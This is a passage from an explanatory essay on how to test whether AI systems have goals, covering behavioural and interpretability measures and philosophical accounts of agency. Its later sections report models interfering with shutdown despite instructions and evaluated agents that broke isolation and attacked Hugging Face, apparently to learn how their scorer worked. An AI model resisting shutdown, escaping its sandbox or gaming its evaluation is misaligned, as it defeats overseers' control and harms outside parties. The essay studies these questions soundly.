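| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
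| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that headed right in all four cases would be like the rock. A mouse that always headed for the side more likely to have the cheese, ignoring the ice, would choose correctly in the top two rows and wrongly in the bottom two. A mouse that chose correctly every time would be responding both to where the cheese is and to the effects of its own movements.

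Kenton and colleagues treat p, q and the mouse's decision rule as "mechanism" variables, which govern how ordinary variables such as the mouse's position depend on one another. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change in response. Their algorithms use these results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives that the decisions serve. The experimenter doesn't have to know beforehand which part of the system is the agent or what its objective is.

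The system must have a chance to find out about the change. If someone moved the cheese once without the mouse noticing, even a mouse that wanted cheese would head the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider changes that last for many trials, so that the mouse can learn from earlier trials.

A thermostat fails the test because it does not change its behaviour when its actions have a different effect. Suppose a builder replaces the furnace with a cooler and connects it to the same switch. When the room falls below 64°F, the thermostat turns the cooler on and the room gets colder, so the cooler never stops. The designers, however, would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not.

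Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a numerical reward). Engineers usually freeze the system's policy after training, and a frozen policy won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. So the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them, which is also relevant to whether the goals are the system's own.

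The test distinguishes between the two delivery robots only if the updated map counts as a new policy rather than as another input to the same search program.

The same choice arises for a language model. Its network stays the same after training, but the model may press a different button if it is told in its instructions that the usual one now does the opposite of what it did.

### Predicting the actions from a goal

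MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object to this dependence on labels. One can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the description that has them. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Following Dennett, their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how useful a goal is for predicting what the system does.

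To calculate it, a researcher first chooses the decisions she is interested in and a utility function U, which says how good each outcome would be if the system had the goal in question. She then takes these steps:

1. For every level of success that is possible, she finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
2. From this set, she picks the policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
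3. She subtracts the accuracy of predicting that the system acts at random.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over π′ in Π of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | information) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here Π is the set of policies from step 1, the sum is over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over what the system does when it follows π. Π includes policies with every level of success because an agent can pursue a goal without being very good at achieving it. For a single decision, each policy in Π gives an action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy picks the best action more reliably.

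Suppose a system has two options and picks the better one nine times in ten. The policy in Π that predicts this best also gives the better option a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.137 − 0.332 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

A system that always picks the better option scores 0 + 1 = 1 bit, and one that tosses a coin scores −1 + 1 = 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so a mouse that goes towards the cheese eight times in ten scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, or about 0.28 bits out of 1.)

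They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. A system with more decisions to make can therefore score higher. An easy goal provides less evidence, because many policies would achieve it. They showed this with a simulated walker on a windy grid beside a cliff. The walker always followed the best policy, but its score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when they widened the goal from one square to three. With four squares, it rose slightly to 18.9.

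The delivery robots show a limit of this approach. With three routes, the highest possible score for one trip is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Both robots always took the shortest open route in the four original situations, so both score 1.58 bits on every trip. The score does not capture the difference between them because it depends only on situations that arise, and the robots differ in what they would do in others.

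Even the rock can get the maximum score of 1 bit for the goal of stopping the water, if we treat blocking the pipe and not blocking it as its two options. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure may not carry over to new circumstances, and suggest that calculating it under deliberate changes like those Kenton and colleagues use might fix this. That seems right, and it would combine the strengths of both tests.

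### Incompetent agents

Both tests can miss a goal that a system pursues badly. Kenton and colleagues' mouse might want the cheese but never work out how the ice affects its movements. It would then have a goal but fail to adapt to a change in p because it is a poor learner.

MEG allows for mistakes, but it fits some kinds better than others. A policy with a moderate β makes mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot. In another experiment with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues made the walker take a random action on a tenth of its steps. It then scored only 2.4 for its real goal, but 26.1 for the utility function that a program found to fit its behaviour best. A likely reason is that random actions are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a policy with a moderate β would make fewer mistakes near the edge.

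Consistent failure is a bigger problem for the measure, because a policy that reliably does badly is as predictable as one that reliably does well. Suppose an engineer connects a delivery robot's left and right wheels the wrong way round, and it moves away from the ward nine times in ten. It scores 0.53 bits for the goal of making the delivery, the same as if it had moved towards the ward nine times in ten. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such policies a negative score. But the robot would then seem to be avoiding the ward, and only someone who knew about the wiring could tell that it was not.

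### Wrongly guessed goals

A researcher may also test for the wrong goal. If she has no goal in mind, she can use MEG to search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. If the class is too broad, the result is trivial, because every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards producing the text it produces. A class that is too narrow may leave out the real goal, which would make the score misleadingly low.

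Two different goals can easily produce the same behaviour in training. In experiments from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often skilfully avoided obstacles but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but it pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

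During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same moves, so predicting those moves well could not have shown which goal the system was pursuing. Moving the coin distinguished the two goals. Including some levels with the coin elsewhere in the training made failure to pursue the coin less common.

The same researchers also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in a world where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected far more than it could use. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar failure in a language model the same year. They gave it worked examples in which it asked for the values of unknown letters before doing a sum. When a sum had no unknown letters, it still asked a needless question.

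These systems are all very old by the field's standards, but the logic of the experiments still holds. To find out which of two goals a system has, researchers need a situation where the two goals would lead to different actions.

CoinRun also shows what can happen when a system adapts only during training. Training had shaped the runner's behaviour to bring it to the coin, but its policy was frozen by the time the researchers moved the coin. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the training process was an agent and the runner probably was not, although it clearly navigated well. MEG has the opposite problem, because it would give the frozen policy a high score in the training levels even if every move were a stored response from training.

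### Ability and effort in language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀)

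R is the system's average performance, R₀ is what random actions would achieve, and R_c is the best that a system with the same abilities could do. Suppose that, when the task is to build a tall tower, random choices give 15 cm on average, a model that made full use of its abilities would reach 17.5 cm, and the actual model reaches 17 cm. The actual model therefore scores (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A less able model that could reach at most 17 cm, and did, would score 1.

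The difficulty is to find R_c. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did every part equally well there. The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
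- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: choose the two towers and also build them, while the program sometimes replaces an action with a random one or inserts irrelevant text.
- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, so one measurement of an 8 cm block was typically wrong by about 0.8 cm and the average of four by about 0.4 cm. The models could take any number of measurements.

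Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but it took no more measurements and built a worse tower than it could have.

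Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, although the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Both scored very high on the plan-and-execute task without doing it perfectly, which is possible because the score accounts for ability. GPT-4o scored lower because it was excellent at building a tower when that was its only task, but no better than the others when it also had to choose the design.

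Language models can perform worse in long conversations, which might have explained the results. To check, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length was not the full explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

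The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, though it still did less well than it could have, and telling it that its answer did not matter made its performance worse.

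A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions, and its developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short. A model that measures each block only once may be balancing the goal of building a good tower against the goal of giving a short answer.

A high score does not show that control is open-ended. A thermostat that keeps a room as close to 65°F as its parts allow would score 1, because it uses all of its limited abilities. Some of the weaker language models kept measuring only because they had got stuck repeating themselves. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this can look like determination.

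### Goal drift

A model may also start out pursuing a goal and gradually stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" with a simulated investment fund. Each model managed the fund's portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some shares suited one goal and some the other. The drift score is the fraction of the budget that the model spends on shares suited to its goal when nothing distracts it, minus the fraction it spends on them in the test. If the fraction falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

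In one experiment, models with either a profit goal or an emissions goal received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch. After 30 simulated quarters, models with the profit goal had drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and models with the emissions goal by 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the model's only goal.

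"Drift" may not be the best word for all of this. The emails worked best when they appealed to aims that developers train into models, such as being helpful to pension funds. A human manager whose investors kept writing to her about pollution might also reasonably reconsider, unless her employer had told her not to. The effect of the firmer instructions suggests that the models were partly weighing one request against another.

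Another experiment changed the goal. The models first had to pursue profit as a means to an end, and then switch to reducing emissions. This is like outcome devaluation in rats, because the same shares are still available but buying them no longer serves the models' goal. Arike and colleagues measured whether the models stopped buying the profitable shares and whether they sold those they already had.

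Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit (more than 90,000 tokens). In the hardest conditions, it sometimes failed to sell a few old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across all the models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong shares, although they were instructed to sell.

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations:

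- *Distance from the instructions.* They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the length of the conversation alone could not account for it.
- *Copying earlier behaviour.* They replaced the model's earlier responses with meaningless sentences. The more of these there were, the more the models drifted, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be affected most.
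- *Reasoning about the goal.* They gave GPT-4o mini the record of a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini then drifted less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong shares for the first time.

Many of these differences and correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence for copying only suggestive. If models do copy their earlier actions, a model that resists 30 quarters of hostile emails may be pursuing its goal or only repeating what it did in the first quarter. Switching the goal distinguishes these explanations, because a model that copies itself will keep buying shares that its new goal gives it no reason to buy.

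At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues also asked the models what their goal was. In the hardest version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in most runs. The models' answers fitted their behaviour, though a model could have worked out its answer from the record of its trades.

These results come from four models that are now far behind the best. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

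### Looking for a goal inside a network

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that behavioural measures face problems when goals are vague or coarse, when the system is uncertain, and when several agents act together. In principle, an experimenter who can design any environment could identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone, but only by assuming that the agent sees everything, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

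Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has released. The model had to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid with walls, and it could always see the whole grid. It made ten attempts at each of 300 random grids.

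The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model had not simply learnt to move in one particular direction. In a version where it had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time.

In the most revealing test, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. An experimenter could check this by calling the object a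 stone and seeing whether the model still tended to move towards it.

They recorded the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from these numbers. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent of the time on grids 11 squares wide. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but located walls less precisely. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1 per cent of the time, so the information is not stored in an obvious form.

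These decoded maps made it possible to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its own representation of the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The case of incompetent pursuit requires this kind of evidence, because it distinguishes a system that has a goal but a poor map from a system that has no goal.

The figure is hard to interpret, however. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would count as correct moves by chance even on a badly wrong map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded maps. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

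They also trained probes to read the model's next ten moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned about its move, and 66.5 per cent of the time from those recorded afterwards. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time from the earlier activations, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since routes often continue in the same direction for several moves. Still, the model seems to hold at least a rough plan.

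A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different square and copied them into the current run. If the model relies on that information, its moves should change to suit the new position. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the words that describe the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing every layer at the description of the grid is much like giving the model another grid, so this is weak evidence that the probes had found the information that guides its moves. By contrast, earlier work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello found that the network's internal representation of the board affected its predictions.

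Even a successful experiment of this kind would have found only the model's representation of where the goal square is. A model that had to avoid the square would need that representation too. To find the goal of reaching the square, researchers would need to identify something they could change to make the model, with the same map, head for a different kind of object.

### Resistance to shutdown

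In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some of OpenAI's models interfered with the shutdown and carried on working, in some runs even when they had been instructed to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation, but researchers disagreed about what goal, if any, explained the behaviour.

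Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but could not do both. They may have prioritised the wrong instruction. A third possibility is that a model resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

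Two changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | If the instructions clearly put shutdown before the task | If the task were already finished |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Allows shutdown | Allows shutdown |
| Determination to finish the task | May still resist | Allows shutdown |
| Self-preservation | May still resist | Resists |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the first change. When they made it clear that shutdown took priority, the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. This is strong evidence that ambiguity explains the resistance of those two models in that setting. It does not rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation that a clear instruction might override.

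In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade then tested more models and many more wordings. Clearer instructions made a difference, but some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in one case up to 97 per cent of the time, so ambiguity does not fully explain the behaviour. Models were also more likely to resist when the warning said that they would never run again. This fits self-preservation, but the wording might also evoke the many stories in which a machine fights to survive.

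The main experiments on both sides always left the model with an unfinished task, so they did not test the second change. Without that test, one cannot distinguish a model whose goal is to stay on from a model that needs to stay on to finish its task. MacDermott and colleagues proved a related result about MEG. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for goals concerning that state as for goals concerning the outcome. A high score for a goal therefore does not establish whether the system pursues it as an end or as a means.

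### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The second dispute about motive concerns a real attack in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

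METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test.

These motives would lead to much the same actions up to the break-in, so the break-in alone cannot show which one the agents had. To tell them apart, we need to know what the agents would have done if they had already had a full description of the scoring program. Most of them should have had no reason to attack if they mainly wanted to understand the program, but they should have attacked anyway if they wanted the answers. An experimenter could also give the agents the answers and withhold the description, which would reverse the predictions.

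METR reached its judgement by examining the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration after the event. Such a record can be good evidence because it can show, for example, what the agents looked for once inside and what they told one another they were looking for. But it covers only what happened, and neither counterfactual appears to have been tested. Models' written accounts of their motives may also be unreliable, which is why Arike and colleagues measured trades instead.

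The agents that attacked may not all have had the same motive. About 500 agents did not take part, and some of those that did may have joined because others had already started. Rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy of the network, with each agent on its own, would show how many still attack.

Understanding the scoring program and stealing the answers could also be two ways to get a higher score. If so, METR's finding shows which means the agents chose, but not whether they were pursuing the score. To test that, an experimenter could tell the agents that nobody would score the run, give them reason to believe it, and see whether they still tried to break in.

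## Whether an artificial system's goals are its own

Even if a test showed conclusively that an AI agent was pursuing a high score, someone could still object that the goal came from the people who built the scoring program and was not the agent's own. A hospital porter who takes medicines to a ward is also pursuing a goal that somebody else gave her, but she took the job because of wants of her own, whereas a delivery robot has only the destination that someone typed in.

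Fulda calls the goals of guided missiles and thermostats derivative, because designers determine them. He calls the goals of organisms intrinsic, because organisms determine their own. He counts only systems with intrinsic goals as agents. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggested that simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

### Goals from self-maintenance

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed an influential account of intrinsic goals, the organisational account, in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). It supports the following argument:

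1. A goal is a system's own only if the system's own organisation sets it.
2. An organism's organisation sets it the goal of staying in existence, because its parts produce and maintain one another.
3. The parts of an artificial system do not produce and maintain one another, and designers or users set its goals.
4. So organisms have goals of their own, and artificial systems do not.

The second premise relies on the idea of a constraint, something that channels a process while remaining more or less unchanged. A pipe channels water, for example, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction. Enzymes eventually wear out, so a cell has to keep making new ones. Let A → B mean that constraint A helps to produce or maintain constraint B. A set of constraints has "closure" if every member has at least one arrow from another member and at least one to another member.

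The biologist Johannes Jaeger uses this account to argue that AI systems are not agents. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he gives the example of a free-living cell, which has three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes and other machinery for synthesis | Make proteins, lipids and nucleotides | An interior in which new proteins fold correctly |
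| A regulated interior | Lets proteins fold and assemble | A steady traffic of nutrients, salts and waste |
| The membrane and its transport proteins | Control that traffic | Synthesis of lipids and proteins |

The arrows form a circle, from synthesis to transport to the interior and back to synthesis. The cell needs matter and energy from outside to survive, but it makes the structures that use them.

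On the organisational account, a cell has a goal because the cell and its parts maintain each other. A bacterium's flagellum takes it to food, the food keeps the cell going, and the cell maintains its flagellum. Swimming therefore helps to explain why there is still a cell that can swim. This explanation doesn't require future events to affect the past, because earlier swimming fed the present cell. The goal is to maintain the whole organisation, and each part ought to do what that requires.

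The parts of a heating system controlled by a thermostat don't make or repair one another. A delivery robot that drives to a charger when its battery runs low comes closer to maintaining itself, since its movements let it keep moving. But charging supplies only energy, and the robot can't replace its factory-made wheels, motors and computer.

### Problems with the second and third premises

Fulda accepts that organisms have intrinsic goals but denies that closure explains them. In his view, the organisational account confuses what a system needs to exist with what a goal requires, since an animal can miss its prey and still survive.

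He also objects that existence is all or nothing, whereas parts can work more or less well. An animal whose body cools itself slightly less well than it should may be uncomfortable but still live for years. A defender could answer that contributions to survival also vary in degree, since a damaged kidney contributes less than a healthy one. This answer accounts for parts like kidneys, but not for goals that contribute nothing to survival.

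Some goals even work against survival, as when a male *Antechinus* mates until it dies. Jaeger says that most self-sacrifice benefits offspring or other relatives. That may explain why the behaviour evolved, but it also means that something beyond the individual's own organisation set the goal. The astronomers who searched for Vulcan are a further problem, because finding a planet would not have helped sustain their metabolism. If their curiosity came from capacities that once helped people to survive, their goal would be about as derivative as the robot's.

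The third premise is true of present AI systems, which depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It is less clear whether it must always be true. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. John von Neumann designed self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata (grids of simple cells that follow fixed rules), and other programs can rewrite their own rules as they run. Jaeger argues that these remain simulations, partly because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware.

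A cell has no separation between its instructions and the machinery that reads them. Its genome codes for the enzymes that read the genome, as if the tape in a machine were building the tape reader. The new enzymes must also fold into shape, a process that depends on the chemistry inside the cell and that the genome doesn't spell out.

This is a real difference between cells and computers, but Jaeger's argument would not exclude a group of robots that mined metal, made their own chips and replaced their own arms, because their hardware would have closure too. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) also favour an organisational approach, but they treat internally grounded purposes as one dimension among several, not as a test sufficient to separate every organism from every possible machine.

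### Whether a goal's origin matters

The first premise is the hardest to defend, because organisms didn't choose their basic goals either. A newly hatched turtle crawls towards the sea because natural selection favoured turtles that did. Someone could reply that natural selection has no goals, so the turtle didn't get its goal from anyone, whereas the robot's destination was first a goal of the person who typed it in.

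A sheepdog's desire to herd is its own, even though farmers produced it over generations by breeding from the dogs that herded best. A young sheepdog may round up the ducks without being asked, even when the farmer wants it to stop.

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, the goals of the research project would explain both why the offspring existed and how they behaved. Those goals would certainly help to explain why the organisms existed, but they would not explain why one of them turned left at a particular moment, just as a farmer's plans do not explain why his dog turned left to chase a duck.

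Training can also accidentally give a system a goal that nobody had, and which therefore isn't borrowed from anyone. The CoinRun agent's trainers wanted it to get the coin, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

A goal's origin also doesn't affect how it guides behaviour. Suppose a technician enters "Ward 6" as the destination of a map-searching robot, while a power cut scrambles the memory of an identical robot and happens to leave the same destination there. Both robots will take the same routes and would respond in the same way to any change in circumstances, such as a closed door, although only one of them got its goal from a person.

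It may be more useful to ask what a system can do with its goals. If the porter's manager sent her to the ward with the wrong medicines, she might refuse because she also cares about the patients, and she could even resign. The robot would deliver whatever someone put in its tray. In this sense, a goal is a system's own to the extent that the system can weigh it against its other goals and keep, change or drop it as a result, regardless of who supplied it.

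No agent, human or machine, could choose all its goals in this way. To revise a goal, it needs a standard for judging that goal. If it chose that standard too, it needed another standard to choose by, and so on. The process has to begin with something the agent was given.

### How training gives a model goals

In its first stage of training, a language model learns only to continue passages that people wrote. Those passages are full of people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts them well has to predict what someone with a given goal would say next.

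*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model that only imitates people could also imitate their goals. It describes two methods developers then use to shape the model's behaviour. One is imitation learning from answers that people provide, which developers call instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with good responses. The other is reinforcement learning, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

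A small example shows how reward can change a predictor's behaviour. Suppose a language model steers a delivery robot. Before each trip, it can either ask the pharmacist whether the corridor is clear or set off at once. Because of the text it learnt from, it asks with probability p = 0.2. It delivers on time in 90 per cent of trips when it asks and 60 per cent when it doesn't, and each delivery on time earns a reward of 1. Let x be the log-odds of asking, ln(p/(1 − p)). A simple form of reinforcement learning changes x at each step by

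Δx = 10 × p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.6)

where 10 is the step size. The first change is 10 × 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.48, which raises p from 0.20 to 0.29. After the second step p is 0.43, and after the third it is 0.61. Real training changes billions of numbers and estimates the rewards from samples, but it also strengthens whatever tends to come before reward.

The formula has terms only for how often the model asks and how much reward follows each choice, and none for deliveries. If asking helped only because the pharmacist then noticed the robot and held the door for it, p would rise by the same amounts. The model might come to aim at delivering medicines or at getting the pharmacist's attention, or it might just acquire a habit of asking. Bengio and colleagues warn of goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, and of goal misspecification, in which the stated goal can be interpreted in ways nobody intended.

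They also expect capable agents to develop the goal of preserving themselves, even if nobody trains them to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if one continues to exist. On the organisational account, self-preservation is the source of all other goals, so a bacterium finds food in order to maintain itself. An AI agent of this kind would instead maintain itself in order to finish its task, and would have no reason to go on existing once it had no more tasks.

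Even a model that only makes predictions can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes agents built on language models as a trained core connected to an engineered "runtime", the software that turns the core's text into actions. Brains instead embed prediction in layers of feedback control calibrated by the consequences of action.

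This arrangement makes it harder to say whose goal it is, because the goal may be one line of text that the runtime passes to the model at each step. If an engineer replaces that line, the same network will work towards something else. It would be natural to say that the goal belongs to the whole system and that the network supplies the skill. Tendencies that come from training, by contrast, stay in the network when the engineer edits the text.

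### Views of present systems

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether present systems are agents partly because they use different criteria for agency. Some look at how a system chooses its actions. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, starts from the fact that nature can't prepare an organism for every contingency. Some organisms are instead feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to achieve them in the present situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. This is close to open-ended control, with monitoring added.

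Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* distinguishes four types of agency in human ancestry. Early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, mammals later developed intentional agency, apes developed rational agency, and the first humans began to act as agents together. Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) suggests that designers who want more human-like AI could learn from this sequence. A thermostat has feedback but makes no informed decisions. An AI agent that writes a program, reads the error messages and tries another method seems to meet Tomasello's criteria for agency, at least in outline, although he writes about natural agents.

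In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because they interact with an environment and learn to act in ways that bring more reward. He thinks those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. The distinction resembles the one between the two delivery robots. His case is strongest for systems that are still learning, since a frozen policy no longer learns from the results of its actions.

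In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) prefer to assess agency by a profile of seven capacities, which a system may have to different degrees, than by a single threshold. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both have these capacities only to a low degree, but they are still very different from a grain of sand in a current. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, but they don't think agency requires goals to come from outside.

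AlphaZero, a program that learnt chess and Go by playing against itself, has been used as an example of growing autonomy. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. It worked out for itself which positions to aim for, but it didn't choose winning as its goal. This fits Popa's claim that any goals an AI system sets itself are sub-goals of those its designers gave it.

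Popa accepts that AI systems can have a kind of agency, but her main concern is who is responsible for what they do. In her example, an app that monitors people's mental health overestimates the risk of self-harm in uncertain cases. Judging that choice requires knowing that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the app fails, she argues, the responsibility lies with its designers, and perhaps with the doctors who considered it suitable for the patient. Her argument is convincing for the app, and it is compatible with the app having goals. An employer can be responsible for what a porter does on her rounds even though the porter plainly has goals.

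Other writers ask how a system exists. Jaeger thinks that algorithms are tools and never agents, however large they become. He says a language model can't set its own goals because people programmed it for one task, completing phrases. But this treats the training objective as the model's goal. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that people only ever want to leave copies of their genes. *Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that language models are autonomous agents, and calls them language automata, but it considers how they might transform their users' agency. At the opposite extreme, *Mind Everywhere* (2026) counts any system that can promote its goals as an agent, including a single cell.

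Some recent proposals ask whether a system can change what it is able to do. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), an agent's history, its surroundings and an adaptive repertoire must always influence its actions and goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the constraints that make it up.
- *Goal-directedness*: it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
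- *Agency*: it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild what it measures, the means by which it acts and the norms it acts by.

The last condition is much more demanding than open-ended control in Winning's sense. The map-searching robot finds new routes, but it can't give itself an arm or decide that quiet corridors matter more than short ones. An AI agent that writes itself a new software tool adds to its means of action, but it would also have to change its standard of success to meet the whole condition.

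*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (Haidemariam, January 2026), a theoretical paper, describes the newest "agentic" systems as already moving towards having goals of their own, since they represent, evaluate and revise their goals. They do this with many sub-goals. Showing that a system had revised its final goal would require evidence that it gave up what it was told to achieve because it valued something else, which a user might well regard as a malfunction.

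The table shows how some of these accounts treat a goal that came from someone else.

| Account | What agency mainly requires | Could the goal come from someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasello | Feedback control with informed decisions | Nothing in the definition rules it out |
| Butlin | Learning to act for reward | Yes |
| Chai and Railton | A profile of seven capacities | Yes |
| Popa | Acting by itself according to a goal or norm | Yes, and people remain responsible |
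| Jaeger | Self-manufacture | No |
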